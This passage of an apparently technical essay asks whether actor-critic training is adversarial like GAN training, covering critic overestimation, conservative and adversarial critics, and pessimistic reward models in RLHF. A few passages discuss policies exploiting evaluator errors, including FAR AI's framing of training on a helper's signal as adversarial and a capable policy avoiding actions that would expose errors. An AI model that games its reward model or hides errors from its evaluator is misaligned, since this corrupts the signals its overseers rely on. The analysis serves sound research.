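The critic is right about the starting action and about the action that the true gradient leads to, but at the action the policy reaches, its estimate is twice the true return. If the critic predicts $x - y$ instead, the policy moves down in $y$ rather than up and ends with the same estimate and the same true return, so the policy turns errors of either sign into overestimates.

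The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let $g$ be the true slope at the current action and $e$ the error in the critic's slope, and let the policy take a step $\eta(g + e)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the critic was exact before the step, its overestimate afterwards is approximately

$$e \cdot \eta(g + e) = \eta\left(|e|^2 + g \cdot e\right)$$

If the slope errors average zero whatever the true slope is, the term $g \cdot e$ also averages zero. The term $|e|^2$ is a square, so errors of opposite sign cannot cancel. It also adds up over the coordinates of the action, so for a robot with twenty joints it is the sum of twenty squared slope errors.

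The proof's inequalities allow equality, so a critic whose gradient points in exactly the right direction need not overestimate. The proof also does not cover a critic that already underestimates $\pi_{\text{true}}$. For steps whose length is not fixed, Fujimoto and colleagues need the stricter condition that the critic is correct on average along the first part of the true update's path. They accept that the overestimation from a single update may be minimal, but worry that it accumulates over many updates.

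### The feedback loop in training

The bias can accumulate through bootstrapped targets, which include the critic's own estimate for the action that the policy now prefers in the next state. Fujimoto and colleagues show that if each fit leaves a small residual error, the critic predicts the return plus the discounted sum of all later residuals. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an estimate 0.1 above its target at every step, the total overestimate is $0.1/(1 - 0.99) = 10$.

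An inaccurate critic may rate a poor action highly. The next update then makes the policy favour that action, and the action's inflated value enters the critic's later training targets.

To test whether this happens in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG for a million steps on Hopper and Walker2d, two simulated tasks in which a one-legged and a two-legged robot learn to move forward. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states. To estimate the true value, they ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes from states in the replay buffer and averaged the discounted returns. The critic's estimates were clearly too high on both tasks.

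A second experiment addresses the policy's role more directly. The researchers trained critics on Hopper with target networks, the slowly updated copies that compute a critic's targets, and varied how quickly the copies followed the originals. When the policy was fixed, the value estimates converged similarly at every speed, though they were more volatile with no delay. When the policy kept training on the current estimates, fast-moving targets made the values diverge wildly. The critic had the same loss in both conditions, so the loss alone cannot explain the divergence. However, the experiment covers only one task, and slow targets prevented the divergence even when the policy was learning.

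One remedy for overestimation is to train two critics and use the lower of their two estimates in the targets. Both critics must then overestimate an action before its inflated value can spread. The second critic only helps if its errors differ from the first's. An earlier remedy used the target network as the second critic, but the policy changes so slowly in actor-critic training that the two networks stayed nearly identical, and the overestimation was similar to DDPG's.

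Taking the minimum greatly reduced the overestimation. The table gives the average return over ten training runs per task for the full algorithm, TD3, and for the same algorithm without the minimum.

| Task | TD3 | TD3 without the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |

Without the minimum, the policy lost between 44% and 80% of its return on three of the four tasks. It did slightly better without it on HalfCheetah, so overestimation is not always harmful. Taking the minimum may make the estimates too low, but Fujimoto and colleagues consider this far better than overestimation, because the policy avoids actions with low estimates and does not spread those errors. However, low estimates can leave the policy exploring too little, as Tasdighi, Werge and colleagues (2024) note in *Exploring Pessimism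 and Optimism Dynamics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

### How a small error can decide the policy

How far an error moves the policy depends on how strongly the policy responds to scores. Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, study policies that start from a pretrained policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ and shift probability towards actions with high scores:

$$\pi_Q(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

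The number $\beta$ sets how much a difference in score counts. Their lemma compares the policy that an exact critic $Q$ would produce with the one that a learned critic $\tilde{Q}$ produces, if the learned critic is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ on any action:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_Q \,\|\, \pi_{\tilde{Q}}) \le 2\beta\varepsilon, \qquad \text{TV}(\pi_Q, \pi_{\tilde{Q}}) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{2\beta\varepsilon} - 1\right)$$

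Both quantities measure how far apart the two policies are. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the policies are identical and has no upper limit. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of actions, so it cannot exceed 1.

An error of at most $\varepsilon$ in $Q$ changes $e^{\beta Q}$ by a factor of at most $e^{\beta\varepsilon}$. The sum that normalizes the probabilities also changes by at most this factor. Each action's probability is therefore wrong by a factor of at most $e^{2\beta\varepsilon}$, and both limits follow from this bound.

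Suppose two actions are equally good and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ chooses them equally often, but the critic overrates one by 0.1 and underrates the other by 0.1. With an exact critic, the policy would still choose each one 50% of the time.

| $\beta$ | Share of the overrated action | Odds | Actual TV | Lemma's limit on TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.2 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 | 0.38 | 3.19 |
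| 50 | 99.995% | 22,026 to 1 | 0.50 | 11,013 |

The odds grow exponentially with $\beta$, but the lemma gives only an upper limit on the distance between the policies. By $\beta = 10$ that limit is above 1, which is uninformative because no two policies can be that far apart.

The policy loses no return in this example because the actions are equally good. If the overrated action is instead worse by 0.1, raising $\beta$ from 10 to 50 with an exact critic lowers that action's share from 27% to 0.7%. With a critic that makes the same errors as before, the same change raises the action's share from 73% to 99.3%. Dong and colleagues conclude that no fixed $\beta$ can both make full use of a reliable critic and protect against an unreliable one.

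A large change in the policy need not cause a large loss, though. In a one-step task, a policy that always picks the highest-scoring action loses at most $2\varepsilon$ compared with the best action, however large $\beta$ is. The lemma's main weakness as a description of real critics is that it assumes the error is small for every action. A critic trained on a limited set of actions may be accurate on those actions and badly wrong on others, which makes $\varepsilon$ large.

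Dong and colleagues looked for the problem in policies that turn random noise into an action over ten steps. An earlier method, QAM, fine-tunes such policies with a critic's gradient and a fixed $\beta$. On a robot-arm task called Can, QAM's training loss rose above $10^{20}$, and its success rate fell from over 80% to near zero. QAM collapsed in the same way at most settings they tried on Can and on another task, Lift. Their own method, TRQAM, adjusts the pull towards the pretrained policy during training to keep the fine-tuned policy's divergence from it near a chosen limit. TRQAM remained stable at all six limits they tested. On 50 other tasks, it succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 35% for QAM.

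These results fit the lemma, but other explanations fit them too. The lemma describes a policy that has reached its optimum, whereas a loss of $10^{20}$ means that the optimisation has broken down. Keeping the policy near its starting point could prevent such a breakdown even if critic errors did not contribute to it. A more direct test reduced the number of critics from ten to two, which should make the errors larger. QAM's average success over ten tasks fell from 37% to 30%, and TRQAM's from 73% to 69%. QAM fell further, as predicted, but only by three points, and its results on some of these tasks varied widely between runs.

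### Where an error can pull the policy

The strength of the case for adversarial pressure depends on whether a policy uses its evaluator as a baseline, a score or a source of gradients. In the earlier task, the true return is $4a - a^2$, which peaks at $a = 2$. A critic for this task might be exact except for a narrow bump at $a = 3$, a bell curve 0.1 high with a standard deviation of 0.01. The true slope there is −2, but the bump adds as much as 6.1 to the critic's slope.

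A deterministic policy that follows the critic's gradient in small steps from $a = 3.5$ towards the peak gets stuck at the bump, because the critic's slope turns positive just below $a = 3$ and pushes the policy back. An error of 0.1 in the critic therefore leaves the policy with a return of about 3 instead of 4. The limit of $2\varepsilon$ does not apply, because this policy climbs to a nearby peak without comparing all the actions.

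A policy that samples actions with a standard deviation of 0.5 and learns from their scores responds to the average score over those samples. Averaging flattens the bump in the critic's scores, so it has little effect on the policy.

| Use of the evaluator | Strongest pull from the bump |
|---|---|
| Baseline | None on average |
| Score, with actions spread by 0.5 | 0.0024 |
| Gradient at a single action | 6.1 |

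A baseline cannot contain the bump at all, because it does not depend on the action.

The spread of its actions protects the sampling policy. Averaging the critic's gradient over the same random actions would also reduce the pull to 0.0024. If the spread shrinks to 0.01, as it may during training, the pull rises to 3.0 and exceeds the true slope again. The spread also does not help against broad errors, such as the error in the line $Q(a) = 3a$.

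The difference between using the critic's score and using its gradient grows with the number of action coordinates. A score can reinforce an overrated action only after the policy has sampled it, and random samples will rarely include one particular combination of twenty joint torques. The gradient points towards that combination even if the policy has never sampled it.

Fujimoto and colleagues warned that deterministic policies can overfit to narrow peaks in the critic's value estimates. Their algorithm, TD3, adds a little random noise to the action used in the critic's target, so that the critic learns similar values for similar actions. Removing this smoothing lowered TD3's return on Hopper from 3,305 to 2,393 but barely changed it on Ant.

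### Evaluators that supply the training signal

FAR AI extends the argument beyond critics to any arrangement in which a helper model assists in training or checking a main model. It asks whether the main model has an incentive to exploit the helper's mistakes and whether it can.

The incentive to exploit the helper is greatest when the main model trains on the helper's signal. In that case "exploiting the helper is part of the training objective", and FAR AI calls the relationship inherently adversarial. A model that imitates human demonstrations has little such incentive, since its training only rewards matching the data. A tool that inspects a finished model gives it no direct incentive, but some pressure remains if developers use the tool's results to decide which training runs to stop or change. In ratings it describes as subjective, FAR AI puts the risk of exploitation at high for training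 on a learned reward model and at low to medium for both imitation and auditing tools.

A policy's ability to exploit the errors of a helper model, such as a critic, depends partly on how much information about the helper is available. FAR AI distinguishes general knowledge of the method, query access to the helper, and full access to its weights. Training on the helper's scores corresponds to query access, while training on its gradients uses information that normally requires the weights. By this standard, a DDPG critic, whose gradients train the policy, is more exposed to exploitation than an evaluator that only scores samples.

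The main model does not have to be sophisticated. FAR AI points out that the adversary may be just stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights. Its researchers also trained programs to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Starting from random weights, such a program won decisively after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time, or 6% against a hardened version. This is good evidence that weaknesses in a strong network can be found with little training, but weaker evidence about critics, because in Go one side's win is the other's loss, and the attacking program trained only to win.

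FAR AI's argument also needs an exception for baselines. A baseline contributes to every update, but the policy cannot exploit its errors. The incentive to exploit errors exists only where a higher evaluation of an action makes that action more likely.

### Statistical bias or opposition

Sceptics can reply that overestimation is an ordinary statistical bias that doesn't require an opponent. If a company hires the applicant with the highest interview score, the new employee will usually be a little worse than the score suggested, even if no applicant cheated, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

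The calculation with slopes partly supports this reply. After a step $\eta(g + e)$, the true return rises by about $\eta(|g|^2 + g \cdot e)$. If the errors are new at every step and average zero, the average rise is $\eta|g|^2$, so to a first approximation the policy improves as fast as it would with a perfect critic, even though the critic overestimates its value.

A real critic's network changes gradually, so the policy can take many steps along the same error. Independent errors partly cancel, and their total grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Over 100 steps, a constant error therefore carries the policy ten times as far off course as independent errors of the same size. Fujimoto and colleagues update the policy once for every two critic updates, partly to make it less likely to take repeated steps on an unchanged critic.

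The critic's errors therefore influence which actions occur under both biased selection and a true opponent, so a low average error on past data does not predict the error on the next actions. Stronger optimisation makes this worse in both cases.

A true opponent would also increase the critic's error even when doing so lowered the critic's estimate. With the line $Q(a) = 3a$, the critic underestimates the return at $a = 0.75$ by 0.19. The policy moves up towards $a = 1$, where the critic is exact, so the critic's squared error falls. An opponent trained to raise that error would move down towards $a = 0.5$, where the underestimate is largest. Beyond $a = 1$, where the critic overestimates, the policy and the opponent would move in the same direction.

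The policy thus acts like an opponent only where the critic overestimates the return. If the critic were exact everywhere, raising its output would mean raising the true return, and the policy and critic would not conflict. In a GAN, the generator's and discriminator's objectives stay opposed even when the discriminator is perfect. The argument from exploitation shows that there is adversarial pressure in actor-critic training, but it does not show that the objective is adversarial.

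An opponent could also keep an error from being corrected, for instance by avoiding the actions that would expose it. The policy gradient does not reward this, although researchers dispute whether a capable trained policy might come to do it on its own. A policy can still deprive the critic of corrective data by accident if it settles on a few actions and stops trying others.

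## The case that the two kinds of evaluator differ only in degree

A third view is that one evaluator can be trained for both accuracy and opposition, with an ordinary critic and a GAN discriminator at the two ends of a range. The clearest examples come from offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and never tries its own. If a critic trained there only for accuracy overrates an action missing from the records, it gets no data that would correct the error. Several researchers have therefore added a second training objective for the critic, which is to lower the policy's score.

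### A critic with a discriminator's loss inside it

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add one term to the usual regression. With $\pi_{\text{data}}$ for the policy that produced the records and $y$ for the bootstrapped target, the critic's loss is

$$L_{\text{CQL}} = \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{data}}}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - y\right)^2\right]$$

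The term weighted by $\alpha$ falls when the critic lowers its scores for the policy's actions and raises them for the recorded ones. A Wasserstein GAN, a variant whose discriminator outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability, trains its discriminator on almost the same expression:

$$L_{W} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[D(G(z))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[D(x)\right]$$

The loss in conservative Q-learning (CQL) combines a regression term with a term, weighted by $\alpha$, that widens the gap between the scores of recorded and generated actions. Setting $\alpha$ to zero leaves an ordinary critic. Deleting the regression term leaves a Wasserstein discriminator without the usual limit on how steeply the score can change between nearby samples. The loss then has no minimum, because doubling every score doubles the gap. The regression term prevents this in CQL, since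 very large scores would be far from the observed rewards.

A one-step task shows how the two terms combine. If the critic can give each action any score, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$Q(a) = R(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a)} - 1\right)$$

An action that the policy takes three times as often as the data does scores $2\alpha$ below its true return. Averaged over the policy's own actions, the shortfall is

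$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[Q] = \alpha\left(\sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a)} - 1\right)$$

The bracket is the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It falls to zero when the policy matches the data, as *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, and the critic's scores are then exact.

Suppose the records contain action A 80% of the time, with a return of 1, and action B 20% of the time, with a return of 2. The policy keeps shifting towards whichever action scores higher, and the critic refits after every shift.

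| $\alpha$ | Share of B where the policy stops | Final score of A | Final score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 52% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 36% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Very large | 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The policy learns the better action when $\alpha = 0$, as it should with an accurate critic, and copies the data when $\alpha$ is very large, as a GAN's generator does. Intermediate values of $\alpha$ give a continuous range of policies that improve on the data to some extent.

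### Opposition that reduces error

Kumar and colleagues built CQL on soft actor-critic (SAC), so SAC's results show roughly what happens when $\alpha$ is zero. Behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, serves as a proxy for a very large $\alpha$. The scores below are normalised returns on simulated robots.

| Robot and source of the records | SAC | CQL | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
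| Hopper, expert | 0.7 | 109.9 | 109.0 |
| Hopper, random and expert mixed | 5.6 | 110.5 | 10.1 |
| Hopper, medium quality | 0.8 | 58.0 | 29.0 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 30.5 | 35.4 | 2.1 |

SAC fails on the expert records, even though they show the task done well. This suggests that it misjudges the value of actions outside those records. CQL's advantage over imitation is largest on the mixed records, because imitation copies the random actions along with the expert ones.

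The researchers also compared the critics' predictions with the trained policies' actual returns. A positive number in the next table means the critic overestimated the return.

| Hopper records | CQL | Lowest of 20 ordinary critics | Policy kept near the data (BEAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert mixed | −43 | 24,050 | 66 |
| Mixed quality | −11 | 2,470 | 1,399 |
| Medium quality | −7 | 885,000 | 4 |

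Fujimoto and colleagues countered overestimation by taking the lower of two critics' estimates. Without new data, even the lowest of twenty critics' estimates was far too high, while the critic trained partly against the policy was off by a few dozen points at most. On this evidence, some opposition can make a critic more accurate about the policy it trains, but the evidence covers only three datasets for one robot, and on one of them BEAR's estimate was slightly closer.

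Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough $\alpha$ keeps the policy's estimated value at or below its true value. The required $\alpha$ shrinks as the dataset grows, and almost none is needed with unlimited data, so the opposition compensates for missing evidence. The guarantee applies to the average over the policy's actions, so the critic can still overrate individual actions. In the example, CQL with $\alpha = 0.5$ values action A at 1.2 instead of 1 because the data contains A more often than the policy chooses it. The proof covers tables of values, linear critics and some neural networks, but not deep critics in general.

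The version of CQL used in the experiments uses an inner maximisation, rather than the policy, to find actions that the critic may overrate. It chooses the distribution of actions that maximises the expected score plus a bonus for spreading probability widely, and training lowers the critic's scores for those actions. The maximum has a closed form, $\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, so the critic's opponent is a formula and needs no training of its own.

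Opposition can also hurt performance, because it pulls the policy towards the recorded actions whether or not they are good. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that CQL's performance on Walker2d and HalfCheetah fell as the share of random actions in the records rose.

### The critic as a follower in a game

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make the opposition explicit by defining training as a game. The policy is the leader and the critic, written $f$, is the follower. The quantity they compete over is how much better the critic rates the policy's actions than the recorded ones:

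$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, f) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\right]$$

Here $f(s,\pi)$ is the average score of the policy's actions in state $s$. The critic minimises $\mathcal{L}(\pi,f) + \beta\,\mathcal{E}(\pi,f)$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is its mean squared error against the bootstrapped target and $\beta$ now sets the weight on accuracy. The policy maximises $\mathcal{L}(\pi,f)$, where $f$ is the critic that minimises this loss for that policy. In a one-step task the critic's loss is CQL's with $\alpha = 1/(2\beta)$.

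In the two-action example with $\alpha = 0.5$, a policy that takes the current scores as fixed stops when it chooses B 52% of the time. A policy that leads stops at 36%, because it accounts for B's score falling further as it chooses B more often.

*Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (2021) describes ordinary actor-critic training as a leader-follower game in which the two players' gains need not cancel out, so such a game need not be adversarial. In Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, ATAC, the adversarial element comes from the term $\mathcal{L}$ in the critic's loss.

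That term guarantees that the best policy found is at least as good as the one that produced the data. The critic can choose the policy's true value function, which has no regression error and for which $\mathcal{L}$ equals the policy's real advantage over the data, multiplied by $1-\gamma$. If the critic chooses another function, $\mathcal{L}$ can only be lower, so the policy is maximising a lower bound on its real improvement. The policy can always reach a bound of exactly zero by copying the data, so the highest bound it finds is never negative.

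This holds for every $\beta \ge 0$ if the critic can represent the true value function and the policy can represent the behaviour in the data. Even at $\beta = 0$, where the critic ignores all rewards, the policy does no worse than that behaviour. Cheng and colleagues note that if the critic can also approximate any bounded function with a limited slope, the algorithm at $\beta = 0$ resembles imitation learning with a Wasserstein GAN.

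On one set of records for the Hopper robot, ATAC beat the recorded behaviour for values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10. On mixed-quality records for Walker2d, it scored 92.5, against 14.8 for the recorded behaviour and 32.6 for CQL. On random records for HalfCheetah, it scored 3.9 against CQL's 35.4, a result the researchers attribute to their fixed learning rate. It also did worse than the recorded behaviour on human demonstrations with a robot hand, perhaps because the policy network could not represent what the people did. The researchers chose $\beta$ for each dataset by testing policies in the simulator, which a developer with only recorded data could not do.

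Their actor-critic method shares some engineering choices with GAN training. The critic's learning rate is 1,000 times the policy's, so that the critic can approximately finish responding to the policy before the policy changes. They limit the size of the critic's weights after every update, as the original Wasserstein GAN did, and found this crucial for stability across all values of $\beta$. When they gave accuracy a low weight, by making $\beta$ small, and trained the policy on the lower of two critics' scores, the policy's loss cycled between the two critics.

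### A pessimistic critic is exact for some other environment

*Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette and Wainwright, 2022) gives another example of a critic that combines accuracy with opposition. The method keeps every value function that fits the recorded data to within a tolerance. For each policy, the critic picks the function from this set that gives the policy the lowest value. The method then chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest.

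The chosen function $\hat{Q}$ is usually wrong about the real environment. But suppose that someone replaced the real rewards with

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{Q}(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{Q}(s',\pi)\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Moving the last term to the other side gives $\hat{Q} = \tilde{r} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{Q}(s',\pi)]$, which is the equation that defines the policy's value function under the new rewards. The pessimistic critic is therefore exactly right about an environment with the same states, actions and transitions but different rewards. If the critic scores an action 8 and the next state 10, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the altered reward for the action is $-1$, whatever the real reward was.

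The result is weaker than it may seem, because the proof doesn't depend on the critic's pessimism. Any function of states and actions is the exact value function of some altered environment. This is true even of a DDPG critic that wildly overestimates values, so being exact in an altered environment doesn't show that a critic is accurate in the original one.

Pessimism ensures that, with high probability, the altered rewards average no more than the real ones over the states and actions the policy visits, provided the set of functions contains a suitable approximation to the true one. Fitting the records keeps the altered rewards close to the real ones, on average, wherever there is enough data, so the critic can oppose the policy only where data is scarce.

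A policy can still learn against a critic that picks a different environment every round. Zanette and Wainwright use an update that multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\eta \hat{Q}}$, where $\eta$ is a step size. If scores lie between −1 and 1, the policy's average shortfall in each state after $T$ rounds, compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight, is at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\log|\mathcal{A}|}{T}}$$

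where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. For ten actions this is 0.43 after 100 rounds and 0.043 after 10,000. The bound holds for any sequence of scores, even one chosen by an adversary, so opposition alone does not prevent a policy from learning. It measures the shortfall in the critic's scores, however, and the error in those scores comes on top.

### Reward models chosen by an adversary

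The same design carries over to RLHF theory. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, optimise a policy against an adversarially chosen reward model. In outline, with a weight $\eta$ on the comparison loss from the basic RLHF recipe, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \min_r\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[r(x,y)\right] + \eta\,L_{\text{RM}}(r)$$

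The adversary chooses a reward model that fits the human comparisons well but scores the policy as low as possible relative to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Without the reference, the adversary could subtract 100 from every score without worsening the fit, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and scores must lie between 0 and 10. People have compared A with B many times and preferred A in 75% of cases, which fixes A's score at about 1.1 above B's. Nobody has compared C with anything. An ordinary reward model might give C a high score by accident, and a policy trained on its scores would then produce C all the time.

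The adversary will give C a score of 0 if the policy produces it more often than the reference policy does, and a 10 if the policy produces it less often, so changing C's share in either direction is a mistake. The policy therefore leaves C's share where it was and shifts all of B's share to A, the only change the comparisons support. This protection needs no new human judgments, but the developer can't learn from it whether C is a good answer.

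### When opposition ends in accuracy

In the examples so far, the critic's loss contains a regression term that pulls it towards the truth. A value function can also become accurate through opposition alone. The value function of the best possible policy, $V^*$, is the smallest function that satisfies

$$V(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

for every state and action. Finding it is a linear program, which means minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Giving each constraint a weight $d(s,a) \ge 0$ turns the program into a contest:

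$$\min_V \max_{d \ge 0}\; (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[V(s_0)\right] + \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\left(r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right] - V(s)\right)$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state. At the solution, $d(s,a)$ is the discounted frequency with which the best policy reaches $s$ and takes $a$, so the weights determine a policy. The value function and the policy optimise the same objective in opposite directions, as the discriminator and generator do in the original GAN. Dai and colleagues (2018) base their Dual Actor-Critic algorithm on this form.

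For a single step with two actions that return 1 and 2, the expression is

$$V + d_A(1 - V) + d_B(2 - V)$$

If $V$ is below 2, the policy's side can raise the total without limit by increasing $d_B$. If $V$ is above 2, the policy's side does best by setting both weights to zero, and the value function can then lower the total by decreasing $V$. The only point where neither side can do better is $V = 2$, $d_A = 0$ and $d_B = 1$. There the value function is exactly right about the best action, even though its objective contains no squared error.

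Gradient training may never reach that point. Near the solution, the simplest updates are

$$V' = d_B - 1, \qquad d_B' = 2 - V$$

which are the frictionless equations of the toy GAN, with the solution moved from zero to $(2, 1)$. The pair circles it forever. A zero-sum contest can therefore have an accurate value function as its solution and still need damping from elsewhere.

### Damping without information about reward

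A penalty on the discriminator's slope damps the toy GAN as regression damps the toy critic, but combining the two toys shows what the penalty leaves out. Let the reward again be $-(a-1)^2$, with its peak at $a = 1$, and let the recorded data all sit at $a = 0$. The policy follows the evaluator's slope $w$, so $a' = w$, and the slope changes according to

$$w' = k\left(-2(a-1) - w\right) - \alpha a - m w$$

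The constants $k$, $\alpha$ and $m$ set the strength of the regression, the opposition and the penalty. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the resting point $a = 2k/(2k+\alpha)$. The friction in the system is $k + m$.

| Evaluator | $k$ | $\alpha$ | $m$ | Resting point | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Discriminator | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discriminator with penalty | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
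| Mixture | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |

Regression and the penalty contribute equally to the friction, so the two kinds of evaluator differ only in degree as far as stability is concerned. But the penalised discriminator still leads the policy to the data at 0, however high the reward is elsewhere, and only regression on rewards moves the resting point towards 1.

### A critic that predicts a discriminator

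Some systems contain both evaluators as separate networks. Generative adversarial imitation learning, for example, trains a policy to imitate an expert without a record of the expert's rewards. A discriminator learns to tell the policy's behavior from the expert's, and its score serves as the policy's reward. A critic typically predicts how much of this reward the policy will go on to receive.

In *ACTUAL*, Goyal, Ke and colleagues (2017) apply a similar arrangement to text. Their discriminator scores only finished sequences, so it is unclear which words raised or lowered the score. The critic therefore predicts, after each word, the score that the finished sequence will receive, and the generator trains on these predictions. They report better results than standard next-word prediction training on several language modelling benchmarks. They had to train the generator and the critic separately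 beforehand, because otherwise the generator learned nothing meaningful.

The critic in such a system has an ordinary regression loss, but its targets come from a discriminator that keeps training against the generator. Suppose the generator completes an unfinished sentence equally often with an ending that the discriminator scores 0.8 and one that it scores 0.2. An accurate critic predicts 0.5. If the discriminator later lowers the better ending's score to 0.4, the correct prediction becomes 0.3, although neither the sentence nor its endings have changed. Training an evaluator to predict returns accurately therefore does not prevent adversarial dynamics if the returns come from an opponent.

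### What each evaluator knows after training

The view that critics and discriminators differ only in degree faces its hardest test at the end of training. When a GAN's generator matches the data, the best discriminator outputs one half for every sample. It no longer ranks anything, and it could not train a new generator. A critic that has converged to the true return $4a - a^2$ still scores the actions 1, 2 and 3 at 3, 4 and 3, so it could steer a new policy to the peak. (A baseline critic never ranked actions in the first place.)

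Mixed evaluators fall on both sides of this line. In the two-action example, CQL with $\alpha = 0.1$ ends up scoring B at 1.6 and A at 1.1, which preserves the ranking but halves the true margin. From $\alpha = 0.2$ upwards, both scores end up at the average recorded return of 1.2, although B is worth twice as much as A. The regression term is still present, but the policy has moved to the point where the opposing term cancels the difference between the actions. Increasing $\alpha$ gradually therefore leads to a threshold beyond which the final critic, like the ideal discriminator, no longer ranks the actions.

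Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning tries to get a lasting ranking out of a discriminator. Yu and colleagues describe its discriminator, which has a fixed form containing a learned function $f$ and the policy's own probabilities:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Only $f$ is trainable in this discriminator. When the policy matches the expert, $D$ is one half everywhere, as in any GAN. This requires $e^{f(s,a)} = \pi(a \mid s)$, so $f$ equals $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. If the expert takes one route 80% of the time and another 20%, $f$ scores the first about 1.39 higher, while $D$ gives both the same output. According to Yu and colleagues, the trained $f$ recovers the optimal advantage function, from which a reward model can be extracted. The optimal advantage function measures how much better or worse each action is than the best policy's expected value in that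 state.

The method therefore avoids the objection, but it needs an assumption that an ordinary critic does not. The theory behind it assumes that experts choose a course of action with probability proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is its total reward, so the actions they choose more often are the better ones. Yu and colleagues also warn that several different rewards can explain the same behaviour. If an expert takes a poor route 80% of the time out of habit, $f$ will rank that route first, and training cannot correct the mistake because it includes no real reward.

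## Whether new data corrects the evaluator's errors before the policy exploits them

On all three views, learned critics make errors, but the views differ on what happens once a policy acts on one. When the policy tries an overrated action, the environment returns the true reward, and a critic that trains on this reward lowers the action's score. For actor-critic training to be cooperative in practice, this correction has to come soon enough to stop the error from misleading the policy, whereas in adversarial training the policy finds errors faster than new data removes them. Researchers can test this by withholding the new data and leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

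### Freezing the evaluator in the toy pairs

In the toy actor-critic pair, the policy moves at a speed equal to the critic's slope $w$. In the toy GAN, the generator moves at a speed equal to the discriminator's slope $p$. Freezing the evaluators leaves

$$a' = w, \quad w' = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad t' = p, \quad p' = 0$$

These are the same equations in different notation, because the critic and the discriminator differed only in how their slopes responded to the policy, and freezing the slopes removes that response. In both systems, the policy drifts at a constant speed without limit unless the slope was zero when it was frozen.

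Suppose the critic freezes at $a = 0$, where its slope of 2 is right. The policy reaches the peak at $a = 1$ after half a unit of training time. After one unit the reward has returned to its starting value of −1, and after five units the policy is at $a = 10$, where the reward is −81.

The policy drifts endlessly because the toy critic is a straight line. If the critic had learned the whole curve $-(a-1)^2$, the policy would move to the peak and stay there, even with the critic frozen. The harm from freezing therefore depends on how wrong the evaluator is at the actions the policy can still reach.

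Most training falls between updating the evaluator constantly and never updating it. Suppose each evaluator stays fixed for $T$ units of time and then refits completely. The critic refits to the true slope, $-2(a-1)$, so each interval multiplies the policy's distance from the peak by $1 - 2T$. The discriminator has no best slope, so suppose its slope is limited to between −1 and 1. At each refit, the slope jumps to whichever of those two values lowers the generated sample's score, and the generator moves a distance $T$ before the next refit.

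| Time between refits, $T$ | Actor-critic: distance from the peak after 10 intervals, starting at 1 | GAN: width of the lasting swing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1,024 | 1.5 |

The policy converges on the peak if $T$ is below 1. If $T$ is above 1, the policy overshoots by more each time, even though each refit is perfect. More frequent refits reduce the GAN's oscillation but never end it.

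### The best response to a fixed discriminator

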